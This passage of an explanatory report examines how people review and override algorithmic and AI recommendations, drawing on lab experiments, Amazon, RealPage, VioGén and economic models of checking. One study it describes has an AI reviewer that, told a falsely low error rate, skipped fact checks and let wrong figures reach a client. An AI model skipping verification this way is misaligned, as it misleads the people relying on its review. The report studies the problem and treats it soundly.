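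The second experiment broke the odds down by the direction and size of the revision. This should help if, for example, large cuts improve the forecast 70% of the time and large increases only 30%, because the supervisor can approve the cuts and reject the increases. Making the contrast between the odds starker had no significant effect at the same level of detail, but when the contrast was stark, giving more detail led supervisors to use the guidance more. A company with good records of past overrides could provide such figures, but few of the companies described earlier kept such records.

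Even a perfect supervisor could correct only the planner's harmful overrides, not the model errors the planner missed. When the planner accepts the AI's forecast, the supervisor sees just one figure and has no alternative to choose. The manager in this report's opening example made 30 useful overrides and 20 harmful ones, and missed 70 errors. A supervisor who reversed exactly the 20 harmful overrides would cut the total errors from 90 to 70, leaving all the missed errors in place.

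### From forecasts to written analyses

A manager who reads a language model's analysis of a market or a borrower has a harder job than a planner who checks a number, because the figures may be right and the argument wrong, or the reverse. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each reproduce only part of this situation.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied bankers at a large German savings bank who saw investment recommendations from a machine-learning model, not a language model, and had the final say on what to tell customers. The bankers changed the advice considerably without lowering its average quality. Customers followed the revised advice more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on risky investments. They followed it about as closely when the bank described it as a banker's advice and did not mention AI.

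A follow-up online experiment found no sign that people thought the banker had improved the advice. They seem to have found the advice more comforting with a banker involved. In this case, greater reliance on the advice left customers better off, but the same comfort could make people less critical of bad advice that a banker had merely approved.

Ordinary users were easier to mislead in an experiment described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. People consulted it more than half the time. When they did, they followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, a catch rate of about 20%, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

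People's accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right, 31% when it was wrong, and 46% when they had no chatbot. If its error rate didn't affect how people used it, the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. A company could therefore get better average results by giving staff such a system, even if they miss four-fifths of its mistakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closest to office work, but its reviewer was a language model. One model drafted briefs for a client, and another reviewed them and could look up the facts. Of the drafts, 30% contained planted errors. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

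The experimenter had written the cost of checking into the reviewer's instructions, so this is a test of the logic of checking and not of human nature. It does suggest that an exaggerated accuracy figure can be more dangerous than a good model. The study also offers a rule for deciding when a firm may stop reviewing:

clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

If the firm can tolerate errors in 1% of briefs, it should first check about 300 and find no errors. A system with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time. By the same standard, 140 briefs without errors would show only that the error rate for that kind of brief was probably below 2.1%.

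### What a laboratory leaves out

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in company records. Logg and colleagues changed only the label on a piece of advice, and Snyder and colleagues lengthened the queue without changing the algorithm. To get this control, experimenters remove most of the context of a manager's decision.

Laboratory experiments often leave out private information, meaning facts that the manager knows and the model doesn't. In the aversion experiments and the joke task, the person and the model saw the same facts, so overriding was seldom a good idea. Such experiments can measure how much people lose by overriding without good reason, but not how much a manager gains by knowing that a customer has cancelled.

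Participants also risked only a few dollars. A loan officer who overrides a score and makes a bad loan may have to explain it to an examiner, while one who follows the score can point to the model, which would encourage more adherence than in the laboratory. A manager whose reputation rests on knowing the market may instead feel pressure to override. Colleagues also affect these decisions, and most of these participants decided alone, whereas the drug company's planners argued over forecasts in 17 meetings a month. Results can also differ between the field and the laboratory. McKinley and colleagues saw larger adjustments to AI forecasts at a retailer but not in their laboratory.

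Repetition is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. The joke task lasted 25 minutes, and some people were already defaulting to the algorithm by the end. Years of the same work might make people defer much more, or a single embarrassing failure might bring back the aversion to algorithms people showed after 15 practice forecasts. Laboratory models also make mistakes often, because participants need errors to catch. Dell'Acqua's better system was wrong in about five of a recruiter's 32 scored cases. If it had been wrong once in a thousand cases, only about one recruiter in 30 would have encountered an error, and the experiment could have shown almost nothing about whether recruiters would notice one.

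## How organizations withdrew or kept managers' discretion

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a year or less, and the researchers fixed the rules in advance. In an ordinary company, executives who see that their staff override a model too often for their liking can change the rules. Amazon withdrew much of its buyers' discretion in this way between 2012 and 2018. Landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software could still reject its prices, but doing so took much more work than accepting them.

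### Amazon's buyers

Amazon's vendor managers bought goods from brands for Amazon to resell. The vendor manager for a detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated a price with the manufacturer and placed the order. The managers lost most of those decisions, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, and Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Both accounts rely largely on current and former employees.

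In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to place its stock orders. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, made this question one of his first projects. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the orders people had placed. This is a reasonable test of routine ordering, but a single year contains few of the rare events for which a company might want a person in charge.

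Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' ordering software, at first as advice. A vendor manager who heard that a brand was planning a big advertising campaign could easily order more than the algorithm recommended.

In 2015 the project, until then called Project Yoda, became Hands off the Wheel. Vendor managers were now supposed to let the system do the ordering. According to Bloomberg, anyone who overrode it had to justify the decision, and the general push to automate made people reluctant to try. TheWrap adds that some changes required approval from a category manager, a much more senior executive. Senior leaders also set high targets for a figure that amounts to:

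hands-off share = actions the system completed without human intervention ÷ all actions

A vendor manager who correctly ordered more before an advertising campaign lowered this figure just as much as one who made a mistake. Neither account gives an override rate, so we don't know how far the rate fell.

Around 2016, software also took over negotiating "lightning deals", Amazon's short sales. Instead of calling a vendor manager, a handbag maker entered its offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many bags it would buy.

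The vendor managers came to approve the system's recommendations because Amazon told them to stop interfering, for reasons that some of them accepted. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, recalled losing the freedom to decide what to order for a big holiday, but told Bloomberg, "It's a better model." Growth was another reason. In TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second excerpt from the book, Herbrich estimates that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000. Amazon cautioned that these numbers were only an example. If they are even roughly right, the time available for each product in a 40-hour week fell from several minutes to between 1 and 14 seconds.

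### Where the buyers went

Amazon says the programme is meant to reassign people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Many vendor managers did become product or programme managers, who develop new services. One former employee told Kantrowitz that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three within two years. In 2018 Amazon also merged the retail group with the team that ran its marketplace for outside sellers, and made what Bloomberg called a rare round of layoffs. The marketplace had been growing faster than the retail business and earning twice the profit margin, so automation was not the only cause of the decline in staff.

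The remaining vendor managers became what Kantrowitz calls auditors. When an order looked wrong, they were supposed to find out which input had caused the problem, rather than enter a better number themselves. In an example from Herbrich's own work, the system was failing to produce forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks, which should be easy to forecast. A review found that misspellings and other variations had left Amazon with 58,000 colour categories. Once staff standardized the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

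Correcting the inputs fixed every affected product at once, which individual overrides could not have done. But somebody had to notice the missing forecasts, and a plausible order for the wrong number of socks would have been harder to spot. With three buyers instead of 12, there were also fewer people to notice such an error or to take over the ordering if the system failed.

### Rejecting a rent

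RealPage sells software that recommends rents for apartments. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords were sharing private lease data through the software and using it to align their rents. The Justice Department's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes in detail how RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations. These are allegations that the government selected to show that RealPage strongly influenced rents, but many of them quote the company's own documents.

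Each morning, a property manager received a recommended rent for every floor plan, such as the building's one-bedroom apartments. The manager could accept the recommendation, or reject it by keeping the previous day's rent or entering another. The manager could accept all the recommendations with one action, but had to reject them one at a time, with a "specific business commentary" for each.

RealPage asked managers to finish their review by 9:30 a.m. If explaining each rejection took ten minutes, a manager with 20 floor plans who disagreed with 12 of the recommendations would need two hours to reject them. Accepting every recommendation would take a few seconds.

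The explanations then went to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. One client complained that the design made it "hard to do anything but" accept. Other clients liked it, and one agreed with RealPage that the checks were a valuable way to stop property managers from acting on emotion. Property managers therefore lost some of their discretion with their employers' consent.

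RealPage sensibly wanted managers to explain an override by citing something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction, and not just a preference for another price. Evidence from demand forecasting suggests that overrides based on such information are the most likely to help. But this standard does not cover cases where a manager thinks the model has misinterpreted information it already has. The white socks were one such case, since the colours were in Amazon's data and the system was handling them badly.

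### Accepting automatically

RealPage's software could also accept recommendations without anyone looking at them. By default, this auto-accept feature covered changes of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off. They could also choose partial acceptance, which would reduce a recommended 5% increase to 4% if the daily limit was 4%.

RealPage trained its advisers to widen the auto-accept limits gradually as clients came to trust the system, with the eventual aim of accepting everything. If a landlord did not want auto-accept, advisers were to suggest turning it on with a limit of 0%, at which it would accept no changes. After that, the adviser only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limit.

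With all this encouragement, we might expect landlords to have accepted almost everything. The department's figures for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023 suggest otherwise:

| Distance between the final rent and the recommendation | Share of final rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1% (RealPage's definition of acceptance) | 40% to 50% |
| Within 2.5% | nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | more than 85% |

If rents within 1% of the recommendation count as adherence, managers overrode between 50% and 60% of recommendations, about the same share as Zara's franchise managers did in 2010. The rate would be higher if only exact matches counted. RealPage's design did not eliminate disagreement, although managers might have disagreed more often if disagreeing had been easier. Some of the accepted rents presumably went through auto-accept, without anyone deciding on them that day.

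The wider bands can't distinguish rents that the recommendations influenced from rents that were close to them by coincidence, though the department argues that the bands show how strongly the recommendations influenced landlords. If the rent is $2,000, the model recommends $2,060 and the manager settles on $2,030, the final rent is about 1.5% below the recommendation. RealPage would count that as a rejection, even though the recommendation may have raised the rent by $30. But if the model recommends $2,040 and the manager ignores it and keeps the rent at $2,000, the gap is still only about 2%. Rents usually change little from one day to the next, so a manager who never looked at the recommendations could often end up within 5% of them.

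The department's other argument is stronger. After a manager had set the rent for a floor plan, the software used it to calculate the rent for each apartment and length of lease, partly from private data about competitors' future vacancies. Even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents that depended on this data. The manager had formal authority over the floor plan's rent but only partly controlled what a tenant paid.

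### RealPage's reply and the settlement

RealPage responded that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, according to PBS. In a June 2024 statement quoted in ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*, it called the claims against it "false and misleading". The acceptance figures partly support RealPage, because landlords evidently did reject many recommendations, but they don't refute the complaint that rejecting one was unnecessarily hard.

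In November 2025 the Department of Justice and RealPage agreed on a proposed settlement. It restricts the use of competitors' data and changes the rules for overrides. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not impede a landlord's ability to reject a price, and may not require landlords to accept prices or reward them for doing so. Each landlord must set its own limits for auto-accept, and a monitor will check on RealPage for three years. An obvious test of these terms will be whether property managers still have to explain every rejection. The terms protect landlords from pressure by RealPage, but an employer can still press its property managers to follow the recommendations.

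RealPage's lawyer described the settlement as the government's blessing for the company's past and planned product changes, according to Ars Technica's *Landlords’ go-to tool to set rent prices to be gutted*. Critics doubted that the terms went far enough. The American Antitrust Institute asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how limits on software features would help if, as the government alleged, recommendations raised market rents even when landlords did not accept them. The Department of Justice stood by its proposal in *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

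### Warehouse managers who refused

Amazon has had more trouble with the managers who assign warehouse workers to tasks. Business Insider obtained internal documents and messages about a trial of staffing software, which IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) describes. The software calculated how many people each area needed and recommended moving workers as the number of packages changed. Some managers ignored it, asked engineers to turn it off or found ways around it. According to the documents, a few warehouses kept more staff than they needed and hid the extra hours by editing time records, much as loan officers at the large European bank edited applicants' details.

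Managers complained that the software reacted too strongly to brief lulls and took people away from urgent work. One pointed out that it did not account for which workers were strong enough to clear a backlog quickly. Another reported that its changes were sending packages round and round the warehouse, and wanted it turned off until someone fixed it. A company would want managers on site to report problems like these. But some managers also wanted to keep workers to protect their own area's output, which might not be best for the warehouse as a whole.

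Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough and that the software needed the power to enforce them. The company calls this "hard enforcement", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Soon after the first test began, a warehouse manager asked for enforcement to be turned off, promising to explain later, and a product manager suspended it within minutes. But in its planning documents, Amazon still made enforcement the goal for 2026 and counted a fall in manual interventions as a measure of success.

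Amazon disputes the main premise of the report. It told Business Insider that the trial involved a small number of US warehouses, that managers remained responsible for staffing, and that one of the documents was an early plan that did not describe the current system.

The planners argued in part that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. They had a point, but if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it could not see how the managers' own plans would have worked. Amazon could learn about both by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, as the car-parts retailer did in randomly chosen stores.

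### Police ratings and job-centre profiles

Public agencies also ask staff to review automated recommendations, often with more at stake. In Spain, police officers question women who report domestic violence and enter their answers in VioGén, a system that rates the risk of another attack. The rating affects how much protection each woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women at the lowest levels from time to time, while women at the highest level receive an alarm button.

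Officers using Viogén can raise a rating if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* repeats the figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

The figure does not fully support that conclusion. An officer who has just interviewed a woman has at least considered her case, unlike a planner who accepts a forecast without reading it. The officer also has some influence over the rating before any override, because he or she enters the answers that determine it. However, if VioGén underrated more than 5% of the women, officers must have left some of those mistakes uncorrected. The New York Times (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had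 refused an outside audit, so the public cannot tell how many mistakes the system made. The government announced a major overhaul a few months later (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

Polish job centres used an automated profile from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person, and a score placed the person in one of three groups, which determined what help he or she could apply for. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to move anyone to another group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that the system deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal. Because profiles were difficult to change, a clerk who left one unchanged may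 still have thought it was wrong.

### How discretion shrinks

The three business cases have several steps in common:

| Step | Amazon's buyers | RealPage's landlords | Amazon's warehouse managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can freely ignore the advice | Yes, at first | Not described | Yes, at first |
| Recommendation takes effect by default | From 2015 | With auto-accept | Tested, then suspended |
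| Only overrides need a reason | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Company aims for fewer overrides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff lose the decision | For many tasks | Within auto-accept limits | Planned |

Only Amazon's buyers clearly went through all five steps, and we don't know whether the targets came before or after they had to give reasons. Zalando, where pricing managers approve overrides in batches, has reached the second step but still lets category managers propose thousands of changes. Poland's rules resemble the third step because they made it harder to disagree with the model than to agree.

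The third step, requiring managers to justify each override, is easy to defend because a company will want to know why its staff override a good model. But it can mislead the company about whether overrides are worth having. Suppose a manager would change 40 of 1,000 recommendations if it were easy, and 25 of the changes would be improvements. If the manager has to justify each change, he or she makes only the 15 that seem most certain, of which 12 are improvements. The rule appears to work because the share of good overrides rises from 63% to 80%, even though the manager now makes 12 improvements instead of 25.

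The rule is worthwhile if the extra mistakes it causes do less harm than the bad overrides it prevents would have done. A company could reduce the bias toward accepting recommendations by also asking managers to explain a random sample of their acceptances. Managers would then have less reason to accept a recommendation just to avoid writing an explanation, and the company would find out whether they had read the recommendations in the sample.

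### Companies that restored or kept discretion

Some companies have given decisions back to people. The clearest example is the Chinese small-business lender that hired loan officers after its AI system refused too many applicants. Amazon suspended enforcement at its warehouses, apparently only temporarily. After a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon also increased scrutiny of software changes that engineers make with AI, which Fortune (2026) reports it called "controlled friction". That restores review of code rather than of managers' decisions. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* mentions that Ford replaced engineers with AI and later quietly rehired them.

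In most of these cases the problem was easy to notice. The lender stopped growing, Amazon's site went down, and a warehouse manager objected soon after the first test of enforcement began. A buying algorithm that ordered slightly too much of everything might cost as much without prompting anyone to bring the buyers back.

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies withdraw discretion. Journalists wrote about Amazon because it was replacing well-paid staff with software, and the details about RealPage are public because the government sued it. Companies that let managers keep their discretion attract less attention. The British-based drug company let its planners keep overriding most forecasts for the fifteen years that Fildes and Goodwin followed it. Zara responded to frequent overrides by changing the screen, and still let its managers set the final price.

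## Economic models of review and approval

Amazon pressed its buyers to stop changing orders, but managers might also stop without pressure, because checking a good recommendation may not be worth the effort. In most economic models of this choice, managers who are completely free to override recommendations check them less as the advice improves and as decisions accumulate. Checking less can save the company money, but it can also leave errors that nobody is looking for.

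### A boss and a subordinate

The standard theory of formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who had people in mind and not software. A boss, whom they call the principal, has the right to choose a project. A subordinate, the agent, investigates the options and proposes one. The model runs as follows:

1. At first neither of them knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.
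2. Each decides how much effort to spend on finding out. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does so with probability e.
3. An informed agent proposes the project he or she likes best. An uninformed agent admits it.
4. An informed principal picks the project that is best for the company, which is worth B. An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal, which is worth αB on average.

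The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's interests match the principal's. An uninformed principal rationally ratifies the agent's proposal because it is probably decent, whereas a blind guess could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps formal authority.

The principal's expected payoff is:

payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of effort

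Being informed is worth B to the principal, and being uninformed is worth eαB on average. The gain from becoming informed is therefore (1 − αe)B. Suppose that effort costs kE²/2, so that each further bit of it costs kE. The principal should go on investigating until the extra cost equals the gain:

E = (1 − αe) × B ÷ k

Suppose that B and k are equal and the agent is informed 80% of the time. If α is 0.5, the principal investigates enough to be informed 60% of the time. If α is 0.9, the figure falls to 28%, or to 10% if the agent is always informed. The principal investigates less because there is less to gain from studying a proposal they would probably approve anyway, not because they have become lazier.

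Now give the principal m agents, and let the cost depend on the total effort spent on all of them. Extra attention to any one agent then costs k × mE, and the result is:

E = (1 − αe) × B ÷ (k × m)

When α is 0.5, a principal with one agent is informed about the agent's project 60% of the time, but a principal with ten agents is informed about each project only 6% of the time. The same logic would apply to the British-based retailer's forecasters, who each had about 6,500 forecasts a week. The economist Joshua Gans extends the idea to machines in slides included in the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He argues that machines gain real authority as people spread their judgement over more situations. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency has a similar effect, because a principal with little time makes only a cursory check, or none if α is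 high enough.

Inattention has a benefit in this theory. Agents work harder when the principal interferes less, because their proposals are more likely to survive. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its principals more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Overload works as a believable promise not to interfere. (A promise to go and play golf would not, they note, because the principal could break it.)

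### When the agent is a model

The argument for overloading managers mostly disappears when the agent is software, but the loss of control remains. A forecasting model does not work harder when its user is busy. The company that builds it might, but the user's workload has a much weaker effect on the company's effort.

Blind approval is also riskier with a forecasting system than in Aghion and Tirole's model. Their agent admits when he knows nothing, whereas a forecasting system normally produces a figure for every product, however little data it has. Approving that figure without checking it is safe only if the system is usually right.

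Although software has no career to advance, α may not be close to 1, because a model can optimize the wrong objective very effectively. The bakery's system, for example, reduced forecast error while sales fell. A manager who overestimates α will check too rarely.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents as one measure of real authority. They warn that an agent who expects a proposal to be refused will not make it, so a powerful principal can have a low count. Similarly, Alibaba's second packing algorithm was designed to change the instructions that packers were likely to reject.

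### When a check pays for itself

We can turn the same reasoning into a rule for a single recommendation. Checking it pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. If a manager checks every recommendation, d is also the catch rate.

Suppose a check costs $5, an error costs $500, and a check catches half of all errors. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, a check saves $10 on average and is worth making. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves $2.50 and is not. For 10,000 recommendations, a manager who follows the rule gets these results:

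| | Model wrong 4% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations checked | 10,000 | 0 |
| Errors made by the model | 400 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 200 | 0 |
| Errors that pass | 200 | 100 |
| Loss from errors | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of checking | $50,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $150,000 | $50,000 |

The catch rate falls from 50% to zero, yet fewer errors get through and the company saves $100,000. Checking everything at the lower error rate would bring the total cost to $75,000. Checks would be worth their cost again at that rate only if the average loss from an error exceeded $1,000.

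With these figures, the manager should check everything if the error rate is above 2% and nothing if it is below. At 2.1%, the model makes 210 errors and 105 get through. At 1.9%, it makes 190 and all of them get through. So 81% more errors get through with the slightly better model, although total cost falls from $102,500 to $95,000. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also put in less effort when they had better AI.

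A model's error rate usually varies across cases. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time overall, but 5.5% of the time on 1,000 new products and 0.5% of the time on the other 9,000. Checking only the new products costs $5,000 and saves $13,750. A manager who knows where the model is weak should keep checking some cases long after checking every case has stopped saving money.

### When the reviewer bears the cost

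The rule assumes that the reviewer bears the full loss from an error, but most reviewers are employees who bear only part of it. Suppose a manager bears $100 of each $500 loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, but does all the work of checking. If a check catches half of errors and the error rate is 4%, each check saves the manager $2 on average but takes $5 worth of effort. The manager therefore skips it, although the company would gain from it. The manager would start checking only if the error rate rose above 10%.

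*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this conflict into a full model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. The model also includes the cost of repairing an error, which reduces the value of catching one. If redoing the work costs $40 and succeeds 80% of the time, catching a $500 error is worth only $360, and the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 2% to about 2.8%.

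In their model, better AI can make results worse. Suppose a worker who does a task by hand succeeds 75% of the time, at a cost of $17.50 in effort, and that success is worth $140 more to the worker than failure. Suppose also that this worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, handing over the task would cost the worker $21 in lost success, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, the loss is only $14 and the worker hands it over. The success rate then drops from 75% to 65% because the AI got better. (The success rates of 75% and 65% and the value of success come from one of their illustrations, with the value scaled up.)

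This perverse result occurs only when the AI is worse than the person, and only among workers who are bad at checking. Workers who are good at checking do better with AI than without it. Huang and colleagues also find that when the employer can observe checks, paying for them makes more workers check.

To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's work on 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. Using AI saved about a third of the clinician's time. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with AI got 15 cases right and the AI alone got 14, so the estimate depends on a single case.

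Checking can also become too expensive. Reading a recommended price takes seconds, but checking a long analysis may take three hours, which costs $180 at $60 an hour. If 4% of analyses are wrong and a check catches half the errors, a check pays only when an error would cost more than $9,000. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to grow, because the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They argue that firms will then find it profitable to use unverified work, especially where the losses fall on someone else. Their argument is theoretical, and it could fail if software makes checking cheaper too.

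### Rare, large and connected errors

An average loss of $500 per error can leave out rare disasters. Suppose 1% of recommendations are errors that cost $500 each, and one more in every 10,000 causes a $1 million failure. The average loss per error is then about $10,400, far above the $1,000 needed to make checks worthwhile. If a check would catch half of these large failures, it saves an extra $50 per recommendation on average, well above its $5 cost.

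As with the short field trials, a manager's own experience may not reveal this. Someone who handles 10,000 recommendations annually has about a 37% chance of going a year without such a failure. The checks are also worthwhile only if the manager would recognize such a failure.

Checking is more valuable when errors share a cause, because catching one can lead to correcting them all. Suppose a single faulty data feed causes all 100 errors in a batch of 10,000 recommendations. Each check has only a 0.5% chance of catching an error, but a manager who checks a random 200 has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If that leads the manager to the faulty feed before any of the recommendations take effect, all 100 errors can be corrected. The checks then cost $1,000 and save almost $32,000 on average. Amazon's misspelled colour names were a fault of this kind.

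Review can also be less useful when reviewers' mistakes have the same causes. Two reviewers who each miss half of all errors will together miss a quarter if their mistakes are independent. If they both miss the same half, the second reviewer adds nothing. Catalini and colleagues worry that when firms use one AI system to check another, both may miss the same errors, and the second approval creates false confidence. A human reviewer who looks only at the model's own data has much the same problem.

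### If skill fades without practice

So far, we have assumed that the chance of catching an error is fixed. If managers who stop checking instead get gradually worse at it, the consequences would be serious.

Suppose d falls from 50% to 20% over several years in which the model is wrong 1% of the time. Then the market changes, and the error rate rises to 4%. A manager in practice would gain $10 from each check and would start checking again. A manager out of practice would gain only $4, which is less than a check costs, so the company would lose $200,000 on every 10,000 recommendations instead of the $150,000 it would lose with a manager in practice. Each decision to skip a check was right on its own, but together they left the manager too out of practice for checking to be worth its cost.

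*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) attributes the long-run danger to this feedback between reliance and skill, not to AI assistance itself. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm can invest in a worker's skill by giving them time on the task, so that they produce less now but are more capable later. Learning in that model depends on the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that it works, so people learn most from an AI that fails about half the time. They learn about a twenty-fifth as fast from one that fails 1% of the time. The model also assumes that people who are already at least as good as the AI lose no skill.

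In our example, checking 1,000 recommendations a year at a 1% error rate would lose a net $2,500. If that were enough practice to keep d at 50%, it would save $50,000 in a year when the error rate rose to 4%. The checking would pay for itself if such a year occurred more than once in twenty years.

The most direct study of whether skill fades comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. All 1,443 procedures they compared were done without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

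That is a drop of about a fifth in three months, which seems very fast for experienced doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that they lost skill. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though we would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes over those months could also explain the drop.

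Beginners may benefit from learning with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors.

Evidence from outside medicine is mostly indirect. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a survey, repeated three times, in which confidence in checking AI answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. People may have become less skilled at checking, or more realistic about their skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which people did better while they had generative AI, but no better, or sometimes worse, once they lost it. This shows that help from AI does not always teach people much,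 but it does not show that they lose skills they already had.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a single model of forgetting to declines in four fields, including aviation, where skills fade slowly. This is weak evidence for the model, which uses a different forgetting rate for each field, since a curve with an adjustable rate will fit many gradual declines. The paper also cites a more useful study, in which students who received hints from an AI tutor instead of answers did not do worse afterwards, so how people use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

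None of the company records described earlier include a test of managers' unaided judgement before and after they began using a model. The assumption that managers lose skill is plausible, and companies would be wise to test it, but nobody has established it for managers.

### Learning from only some of the outcomes

The review rule also assumes that managers know how often the model is wrong. They have to learn this from experience, but *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that experience may not be enough. In its example, a doctor uses a machine's advice to decide whether to order biopsies. A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right. If the doctor orders none, nobody finds out, and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

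Suppose the doctor would spot 80% of cancers and raise false alarms for 20% of healthy patients. The machine might be better (90% and 10%) or worse (70% and 30%), and the doctor does not know which. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have cancer. If the doctor follows the machine's advice every time, the results are:

| | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies that find cancer | 45 | 35 |
| Biopsies that find nothing | 95 | 285 |
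| Missed cancers (doctor does not see) | 5 | 15 |
| Healthy patients correctly left alone (doctor does not see) | 855 | 665 |

Even if the machine is in fact the better one, the doctor trusts it less and less as it finds 45 cancers and raises 95 false alarms. Each cancer it finds is mild evidence in its favour, because the better machine is 1.3 times as likely as the worse one to flag a patient with cancer. Each false alarm is strong evidence against it, because the worse machine is three times as likely to raise one.

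The doctor is overlooking all the patients for whom the machine advised against a biopsy. A worse machine would have recommended 320 biopsies instead of 140, so the lower number is a sign of the machine's quality.

Once trust is low enough, the doctor relies on their own judgement again. Some of the patients they biopsy are now ones the machine advised against biopsying, so the doctor also sees cases where that advice was correct. Trust recovers, the doctor starts to follow the machine, and the false alarms lower trust again. The doctor never settles whether to trust the machine and keeps overriding it from time to time, even though it performs better. With these accuracy figures, this happens whenever fewer than about a third of patients have cancer.

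The opposite mistake is possible when acting is usually right. If the machine is worse but more than about 65% of cases call for action, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better. The same can happen in lending. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and a poor model approves 70% of these and 30% of the rest. The lender makes 660 loans and only 30 default, which looks like a good record. It never sees that 270 of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

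These results offer another explanation for persistent overrides. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, points out that people who keep overriding a good machine may have learned from a biased set of cases rather than distrust machines in general. This explanation would be hard to tell apart from algorithm aversion in a company's records, since both predict too many overrides of a good model.

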